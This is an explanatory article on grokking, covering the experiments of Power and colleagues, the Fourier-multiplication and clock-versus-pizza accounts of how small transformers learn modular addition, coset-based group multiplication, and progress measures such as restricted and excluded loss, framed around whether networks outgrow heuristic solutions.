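# Do neural networks outgrow heuristics? Grokking and the change from memorized to general solutions during training

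## The discovery of grokking and the question it raises

Some neural networks fit their training data early but generalize to unseen data only much later, a pattern called grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it from experiments at OpenAI. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's word "grok", which means to understand something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it. In the cases researchers have since analyzed, the late improvement came as the network went from storing its examples one by one to using a procedure that computes the answer. Some larger models appear to rely on collections of partial rules, and it is an open question whether longer training would replace these too.

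### Networks, training and weight decay

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, researchers collect inputs with their correct outputs and split them into two groups. They use the training data to adjust the weights and hold back the test data to check whether the network gives correct outputs for inputs it was not trained on. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. In each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, a computer calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss on the training data, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. At some point the test loss may start to rise while the training loss keeps falling. This is called overfitting, and engineers usually stop training when it happens.

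Most networks in this field choose an answer from a fixed list, such as the numbers from 0 to 96 or the words in a vocabulary. The network gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is small when the correct candidate has nearly all the probability. A network that already gets every training example right can therefore still lower its loss by raising the correct logits further above the rest.

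The transformer, the design behind current language models, represents each token in a sequence (a word, digit or other symbol) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position to another, and a block of simple units called neurons processes each position separately. The result at the last position gives the logits for the next token. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation from input to output. A network can contain several circuits, and their contributions to the logits add up.

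The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it measures their overall size. Weight decay shrinks all weights steadily during training. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as minimizing L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² instead of the training loss L(θ), where θ is the vector of weights, ‖θ‖ is its norm and λ is the strength of the decay.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the effect with a model that has only two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1), so the first output is 0. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both weights equally, and after about ten steps they are near (0, 2), with almost no training loss. The model now doubles the second number and ignores the first, so it would return 8 for 3 + 4. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example equally well, but (1, 1) has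 the smallest norm, √2 (about 1.41), compared with 2 for (0, 2). Over a few hundred more steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. With weaker decay, the weights stayed closer to the line but moved more slowly.

### What Power and colleagues found

An OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident when a member who was training a small network on arithmetic went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. By the time anyone looked, the network had become accurate on questions outside its training data. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) recounts the story from a talk by Alethea Power.

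The experiments that followed used complete tables of binary operations, which combine two elements into a third. Many of them were in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. Power and colleagues mostly worked modulo 97. Their best-known example is division, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. With division by zero left out, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and had to fill in the other half. Each number was given to the network only as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

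The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, more than enough to store about 4,700 equations. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the hidden half showed very little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only near 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. A researcher following the usual practice would have stopped the run at a tiny fraction of its length and concluded that the network could not learn division.

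Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, measures the delay by dividing the number of steps until test accuracy passes some threshold by the number until training accuracy passes it. For the division run, this ratio is around a thousand. The team deliberately made that run an extreme case, training it without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. The most famous example of grokking therefore does not depend on weight decay, the pressure that later explanations rely on most.

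The length of the delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. The team varied this share for the table that combines rearrangements of five objects. When the share was around 25 to 30%, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training data stayed about the same or fell slightly. With much larger shares, the training and test curves rose nearly together, without grokking. The effect therefore occurs in a range of dataset sizes just above the minimum the network needs to generalize within its training budget. On the same table, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other training changes the team tried. Adding noise to the training process also helped, and the learning rate (the size of each step) had to be within a roughly tenfold range.

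The networks did not generalize on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they fitted the training entries but failed on the held-out ones within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. The messiness of the formula does not seem to explain this, because the networks did generalize on an equally untidy operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even.

The team also corrupted some training entries by giving them wrong answers. The networks still reached perfect training accuracy at some point, wrong answers included, and up to 1,000 corrupted entries did little harm to generalization. A network can evidently learn a rule and also memorize exceptions to it, but it does not always keep the exceptions. Quanta Magazine describes a University of Maryland experiment in which a network first fitted the errors in its data and, once it had grokked, gave the correct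 answers even for the corrupted entries.

### Three ways to add two numbers

Describing a network's change as "from memorization to generalization" leaves out a third possibility, and the argument about larger models depends on it. Suppose a network has trained on two-digit sums, including 34 + 52 = 86.

A memorizing solution fits the training examples one by one. It returns 86 for 34 + 52 if that sum was in the training data, but it can only guess at sums that weren't. A heuristic is a rule that is right on some range or pattern of inputs, including unseen ones, but not on all inputs. For example, adding the digits column by column and dropping every carry gives the right answer for 41 + 27, even if that sum wasn't in the training data, but the wrong answer for 37 + 25. A general algorithm is a single procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, such as column addition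 with carrying.

| Solution | 34 + 52 (training data) | 41 + 27 (unseen, no carry) | 37 + 25 (unseen, carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing solution | 86 | a guess | a guess |
| Heuristic (drop the carry) | 86 | 68 | 52, wrong |
| General algorithm | 86 | 68 | 62 |

All three solutions give the same answer on the training example, so training loss does not distinguish them. Zhao makes the same point with three sums modulo 5, which a lookup table and the rule of addition fit equally well. The memorizing solution fails on unseen sums, but the heuristic fails only if some of those sums need a carry. High test accuracy by itself therefore does not establish that a network has learned a general algorithm. Modular tables avoid this problem because they are finite. The test data are all the remaining entries, so a network with a perfect score on them is right on the whole table.

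By these definitions, the two-weight model at (0, 2) had learned a heuristic, "double the second number", which is correct for 3 + 3 and every other sum of two equal numbers.

A language model can produce an answer by combining many heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each respond to some numerical pattern and raise the logits of many answers at once. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the logits of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons do the same for other sets of answers, and the model outputs 158 because it gets the largest total increase. They call this a "bag of heuristics" because the heuristics are independent and follow no single procedure.

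The line between heuristics and algorithms is less sharp than the table suggests. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that a standard parallel circuit for addition also looks like a collection of simple local operations when one inspects it unit by unit. On this view, the circuit is an algorithm because a short description generates all its pieces, and a bag of heuristics has no such description.

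### The claim that heuristics are a passing phase

The interest in what becomes of heuristics comes partly from a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can recover it from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

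√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be that the action leads to the given state at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other that it does so more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so the value of k at which its choice flips reveals P. The recovered model is more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent fails less often.

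The theorem assumes a fully observed environment, and Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extend the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

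Some capable sequence models nevertheless seem to model their subject poorly. A sequence model's implicit world model consists of the states and transitions that its outputs or internals imply about what it was trained on. This world model is coherent if it treats all histories that end in the same state alike and tells different states apart. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found incoherent world models in several domains. For example, a transformer that gives good taxi directions in Manhattan has an implied street map that hardly resembles the real one. These findings don't contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that meet its conditions, but they are in tension with the broader expectation that competent models have structured world models. That tension would ease if the incoherence were temporary.

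Grokking suggests how a network might outgrow heuristics. The LessWrong report's best guess was that Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, works out the board with a bag of independent heuristics. A commenter called this "analogous" to the stage before grokking and proposed training a narrower network on less data to see whether an algorithm would emerge. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) considers a similar possibility, that grokking might clean up disordered internal representations. It treats this as attractive but leaves open how often it happens in practice.

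The general form of this idea, the transience claim, is that incoherent heuristic solutions are a training phase that further training would replace with a structured model. The argument for it requires five premises.

1. **The network can represent a general solution.** Some setting of its weights has to implement one. Another commenter on Othello-GPT saw a difficulty here, since the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 steps in sequence and the network has eight layers.
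2. **Training pressure favours the general solution over the solution in place.** When both fit the data, something in training must still separate them, as weight decay separates (1, 1) from (0, 2). In larger networks the comparison may turn on circuit efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.
3. **Gradient descent reaches the general solution in the time available.** A solution with a smaller norm can exist and still lie beyond any affordable number of steps, or off the path that training takes.
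4. **The general solution lasts once the network has reached it.** Training usually continues after the change, and it must not undo what it has produced.
5. **Heuristics give way as memorized tables do.** A memorized table gives no correct answers beyond the training data, and it has to store each example separately. A heuristic covers many examples with one rule and is often right on new ones. The premise is that these advantages do not protect it.

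The first four premises would apply to a change between any two solutions. The fifth extends the evidence from small networks that memorized a table to models that never relied on one. If any of the five fails for a particular model and task, longer training may not remove the heuristics.

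## The algorithm that networks learn for modular addition

The first premise of the transience claim is that a network can represent a general solution. Researchers have checked this for modular addition by analyzing the internals of networks that had grokked. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The procedure, which they call Fourier multiplication, places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation.

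### Fourier multiplication step by step

Suppose a network adds numbers modulo p. Each number a corresponds to the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are around the circle. Sines and cosines repeat after a full turn, so they account for wrapping around automatically. Modulo 7, for example, 9 and 2 are at the same point on the circle. The network does the following for each frequency it uses.

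1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in its embedding, the table that gives each input token its list of numbers.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from trigonometry:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

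The network then sums the scores from all its frequencies to get the logits. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the c that equals a + b modulo p gets the highest score. The third step is easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as output weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, while most parts of a network only multiply inputs by fixed weights and add the results.

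For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2 on the circle. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
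|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone ranks the right answer first, but with frequency 1 the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.62, a lead of only 0.38. When the three frequencies are added, their waves all peak together at the right answer, which scores 3. At every other answer, low values of some waves offset high values of others and the total is −0.5, so the lead grows to 3.5.

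Using several frequencies helps more when the modulus is larger, because the numbers lie closer together on the circle. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a tiny error in the network's arithmetic could change its output. A larger gap protects against such errors and also lowers the training loss.

A few frequencies are enough. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, consider a network that adds up m such cosines, with frequencies drawn at random, for a modulus n. They prove that the right answer leads every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

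m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of n = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its score. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in trained networks and found that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

### The evidence from a network that adds modulo 113

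Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible sums. It fitted the training data early and generalized after about 10,000 passes through that data. They then looked for waves in its weights with a Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

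The same five frequencies appear at each later stage. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in output. The weights that turn neuron outputs into logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The multiplication, which is the most important step, is also visible in the neurons. For frequency 14, the combination of neuron outputs that feeds the cosine pattern is about 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of cos(w(a+b)), as the identity requires.

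A close fit could still describe something the network does not rely on, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was slightly harmful noise. Keeping only the part of the neurons' output that lies along the ten patterns halved the loss. Keeping only the part outside those patterns gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. These interventions are the best reason to believe that the network computes its answers this way, and the researchers later used them to track the circuit's growth during training.

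Similar structure appears in quite different models. In *Assign and Add*, a 2026 study of compositional arithmetic, one neuron almost exactly matches a formula that Andrey Gromov derived for modular addition in 2023. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a model that generates pictures of the answer, and finds periodic features that combine through the same identities. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks and finds that the random starting weights largely determine which frequencies a network adopts.

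### Clocks and pizzas

Whether all networks reach the same endpoint is a separate matter. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that they learn at least two algorithms. The "clock" is Fourier multiplication as described above, with attention doing the multiplying. In the "pizza", the network skips the multiplication and takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

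cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second factor gives the midpoint's direction, which depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. To find the slice, the network has to double the angle, and it can do this with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for standard neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, because two neurons with opposite signs add up to |x|. The resulting score is

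|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite at frequency 1. The factor is only 0.22, which shrinks the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequencies 2 and 3 the same two numbers lie closer together on the circle, and the factors are 0.90 and 0.62. Summed over all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.75 and its best rival 0.22. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies even more than a clock network does.

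Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be constant. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits for each circle they isolated, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors at particular differences a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. When they gradually changed attention from constant to normal, the trained networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock.

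A single pizza circle is a heuristic, and a network that adds up several resembles a bag of heuristics. The combination still counts as an algorithm, because one formula generates all the circles and only the frequency changes. Finding partial rules inside a language model therefore does not rule out a general algorithm, which can be built from such rules.

Moisescu-Pareja and McCracken, who both worked on the theorem on frequencies, led a reply to the claim that networks learn two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), they and their colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. The input to each first-layer neuron is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are shifts the neuron learns. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group's input depends on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which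 are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly identical results for the two kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, rather than already added together, keep four coordinates, and the disc is a flattened version of the larger shape those coordinates describe.

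The reply is persuasive about the two published networks because it examined the same weights, but it has limits as a general account. The new networks were trained on 90% of the table, far more than in typical grokking experiments, and the mathematics assumes neurons of the simple form above. Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and about 6 to 12% of deeper ones, had circular embeddings by their criterion. That criterion is strict, since an embedding direction that mixes two frequencies fails it, but nobody has shown that all the remaining networks use the same method.

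McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers every version of the algorithm. Each neuron is active only for a set of answers that lie close together on its own circle, and the network picks the answer that the active neurons' sets have in common. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. At this level of description, the networks they studied all appear to learn the same algorithm, though the frequencies and the details of the arithmetic vary.

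The final algorithm is also coherent in the sense that matters for world models, with one qualification. An ideal clock network maps all pairs with the same sum to the same internal representation, so it keeps no information about which pair it was given. A pizza network gives all these pairs the same answer, but its confidence still depends on the difference between the two numbers.

### Other groups and a dispute about what networks compute

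Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse that undoes it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended Fourier multiplication to all finite groups. The extended algorithm replaces each position on the circle with a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combined operation ab. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The network scores each candidate c by taking the matrix for ab followed by the inverse of c and computing its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the earlier score.

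Chughtai and colleagues mainly tested networks on the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, where the order of combination matters. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's logits. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Across seven groups, they found the same general procedure in every network, but the number and choice of representations varied with the random starting weights.

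The network learned the parity representation around epoch 250 and the matrix representation around epoch 50,000. Parity alone narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 rearrangements. The network kept this correct but partial rule as part of its general solution. Seven neurons still computed parity at the end of training, and removing their contribution raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond parity. Instead, in 128 networks trained on this group and 100 trained on rearrangements of six objects, over 99% of the neurons sorted rearrangements into cosets. A coset is a block of related group elements, such as all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular position.

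In a typical neuron, the first and second rearrangements each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on their cosets. The two contributions add up to zero if the combined rearrangement puts, for example, object 5 in position 1, and to a nonzero number otherwise. The neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so other neurons with the signs reversed are needed to detect those cases. Together, the 25 pairings of object and position identify each of the 120 rearrangements.

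Unlike matrix multiplication, this account predicts that the network should do better when its neurons output absolute values, because only the difference between zero and nonzero matters and each neuron then responds to both positive and negative values. Stander and colleagues made this change without retraining, and accuracy stayed perfect while the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also explain that the earlier evidence looked convincing because the number of cosets that two rearrangements share rises and falls with the trace that Chughtai and colleagues had measured. The result favours cosets as the account of what individual neurons do. Still, two teams with complete access to the same small network design disagreed about its algorithm, which shows how uncertain such work can be.

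*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with reconciling the two descriptions. Its own results show how much the task determines in advance what a network ends up learning. Using only the group's multiplication table, Jeong and colleagues computed which directions in the input space the embedding needs. For rearrangements of five objects, the embedding needs 16 of the 120 available dimensions, and exactly two 16-dimensional subspaces work equally well. Ordinary networks ended training with a median of 90.5% of their embedding in one of these subspaces.

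When Jeong and colleagues confined the embedding and the output weights to such a subspace from the start, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they left only parity available, no network could exceed an accuracy of 1 in 60 over the whole table, a limit they had also calculated beforehand. The first result suggests that most of the usual delay comes from finding the right representation of the inputs. Neither result establishes how the neurons then use that representation.

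### Polynomials that networks fail to learn

The networks that Power and colleagues trained never generalized on x³ + xy² + y. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in such failures. They trained one-layer transformers on many formulas modulo 97, using 30% of each table and up to 300,000 steps. The networks generalized on a² + b², (a + b)² and (a + b)⁴, but failed on a³ + ab and on a² + ab + b², which differs from (a + b)² by only one ab term.

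Formulas built from one sum or product seem easier because the network can reuse a method for elementary arithmetic. To compute (a + b)², it can add on the circle and then relabel each sum with its square. The formula ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with relabelled inputs. The formula a² + ab + b² has no apparent shortcut of this kind, and the failed networks showed no clear wave pattern in their embeddings.

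Despite these failures, the networks may still have been able to represent a solution. The same kind of network generalized on a² + ab + b² when trained on 80% of the table, and on a³ + ab when trained on 90%. Training on a² + b² and (a + b)² at the same time also helped with a² + ab + b², even at 30%. Joint training with (a + b)³ raised test accuracy on the polynomial from the original experiments, but accuracy levelled off below 100%.

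Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, tested networks that could not represent some formulas. The neurons raised their input to a fixed power k, so a network of any width could only produce combinations of k + 1 particular waves. If a formula was outside that set, the network could not fit even the training examples. Whether the formula was in the set predicted success or failure in 99.8% of 585 runs, and none of these networks grokked. Standard networks memorized all the same tasks and generalized on the harder ones thousands of steps later. A network that has fitted its training data but fails on the rest, as in Furuta and colleagues' experiments, is therefore more likely to lack data, time or a suitable training pressure than capacity.

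Premise 1 therefore holds for modular addition and the groups tested, where researchers have found general solutions in the trained weights. It also holds for most of the polynomials, where the evidence is the networks' test accuracy. It remains unproven for x³ + xy² + y. All these tasks are favourable cases because each has two inputs and a finite table, and one layer can do the necessary work in parallel. They do not settle whether the premise holds for tasks like Othello, where the obvious method takes many steps in sequence.

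## Measuring the change before test accuracy shows it

Once researchers know which algorithm a network ends up with, they can look for early traces of it in checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. Nanda and colleagues did this for the network that adds modulo 113 and found that its general algorithm had been developing for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) while test accuracy stayed flat.

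They tracked this growth with progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals that change smoothly while a circuit forms, before the network's behaviour changes. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 for sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on whether a few positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that their measure, the Fourier gap, came from the mathematical structure of that task. Nanda and colleagues instead derived theirs from the algorithm they found inside a trained network.

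Accuracy can hide progress because an answer counts as right only when the correct candidate has the highest logit. In an example from Zhao, a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question and still scores zero, because one wrong answer is always slightly more probable. This threshold cannot fully explain grokking, because test loss has no such threshold and also stays high for most of the delay.

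### Restricted and excluded loss

Restricted and excluded loss both use the five key frequencies of the finished network. For each checkpoint, Nanda and colleagues split the logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs into waves.

The restricted loss is calculated from only a constant and the 20 wave terms that Fourier multiplication uses, four for each key frequency. It measures how well the network would do if Fourier multiplication were its only circuit. When the network has only memorized its examples, the restricted loss is high because the key frequencies contain almost nothing useful. It falls as the network starts to compute the answer.

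The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the five key frequencies. A memorizing solution should not depend on those frequencies in particular, so its contribution should be spread over all frequencies and survive the removal. A low excluded loss therefore means that memorization alone can account for the training answers, while a high one means that the network relies on Fourier multiplication even for the examples it was trained on.

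Nanda and colleagues also tracked two simpler quantities, the Gini coefficient of a weight matrix's Fourier components and the sum of squared weights. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the components are equally large and close to 1 if a few dominate. The sum of squared weights is the square of the parameter norm.

### Three phases in one training run

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run, which used a weight decay of 1, into three phases.

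| | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat and low | low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During memorization, the training loss fell with or without the key frequencies, so the network was not yet using them. The Gini coefficient hardly changed.

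For the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test curves barely changed. The excluded loss rose over this period, which means that the network increasingly depended on Fourier multiplication for sums it had already memorized. The restricted loss began to fall, and the cosine waves expected from the algorithm grew steadily in the logits. The sum of squared weights also fell smoothly, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives the formation of the circuit.

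Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup. The sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the Gini coefficient rose sharply as the network lost the components it had used for memorizing.

Removing these components can improve test accuracy because the logits of different circuits add up. Suppose the general circuit scores the correct answer for an unseen pair 5 points above every other candidate. The memorizing components developed to fit other pairs, so their effect on this one is arbitrary, and they might add 8 points to one of the 112 wrong candidates. The network then gives that wrong answer. If weight decay shrinks the 8 points to 4, the network answers correctly, even if its general circuit has not changed. When this happens for thousands of unseen pairs at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

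Nanda and colleagues produced some of this improvement at earlier checkpoints by keeping only the key frequencies in the logits. This removed the interference and made accuracy higher than that of the unmodified network. The phases overlap, though. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the general circuit was still improving while the memorizing components shrank.

Four more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. All four finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the jump came at a different time in each.

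### What a single checkpoint can hide

At epochs 2,000 and 9,000, the main network had much the same accuracy, nearly perfect on the training data and poor on the test data. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the general circuit, which had barely begun to form at epoch 2,000, was largely in place by epoch 9,000.

This matters for the transience claim because a model that performs poorly on new inputs or has an incoherent world model at one checkpoint may still be forming a general circuit. But neither problem is evidence that it is. Researchers need several checkpoints and a suitable progress measure to tell whether a general circuit is forming.

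A checkpoint saved when test accuracy jumps can also be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In simple networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank at the jump was three to five times its final value, and it kept falling for 10,000 steps or more. Truong also compared two networks whose weights were held to slightly different overall sizes. Their effective ranks were about 46 and 48 at the jump. With further training, the second network's rank fell to about 12, while the first, which had generalized only partly, stayed near 42.

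How much of this simplification happens after the jump depends on the network's design. Truong added layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, to a transformer and changed nothing else. The share of the simplification complete at the jump fell from 87% to 25%. Other measures settle before the jump. In work by Sivasankar that Truong cites, a measure of how well Fourier circuits are synchronized reached its later level an average of about 1,700 steps before the jump. Test accuracy can still collapse long after the solution has settled, and researchers have looked for this change in the spectra of the weights.

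### Limits of measures built on a known algorithm

Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by inspecting the finished network, so they could calculate restricted and excluded loss only after training. They describe a variant that calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest value. This avoids the need to know the key frequencies in advance, but it still assumes that the solution consists of waves. A different task would need new measures, and finding the existing ones took a lot of manual work even for a one-layer network. The measures also don't predict when test accuracy will jump, because there is no known value of the restricted loss at which the jump must follow.

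Excluded loss may not separate a heuristic from the general algorithm. It can separate memorization from the general algorithm because a memorizing solution should be spread over all frequencies, while the general one is concentrated in a few. But a heuristic also has regular structure, and it may share components with the general algorithm, as the parity rule did in networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Removing the general algorithm's components could then damage the heuristic too.

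Even with a known algorithm, these measures may give almost no warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct outputs form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so a restricted loss is easy to define. In one typical run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600. In the four runs where they calculated the restricted loss, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The checkerboard pattern was also almost absent from the hidden layer they examined until about when test accuracy jumped.

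Lin and Wang found an earlier change by intervening in training. They raised or lowered weight decay by up to 5% for 500 epochs, restored it, and measured how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the delay before generalization, the timing didn't consistently follow the size or direction of the adjustment. From about epoch 5,000 in the typical run, the network consistently generalized sooner the more they raised weight decay and later the more they lowered it. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy. The parameter norm, by contrast, stayed within about 4% of its earlier value throughout the delay.

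Something in the network's training had therefore changed long before the jump, although the restricted loss did not show it. The method is impractical for forecasting grokking because Lin and Wang had to continue training from 3,310 altered versions of that one run and wait to see when each generalized.

### Measures that do not require the algorithm

Some researchers have looked for measures that don't require knowing the final solution. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, such measures apply to many tasks but are less interpretable. They can show that a network is changing internally, but not which algorithm is forming.

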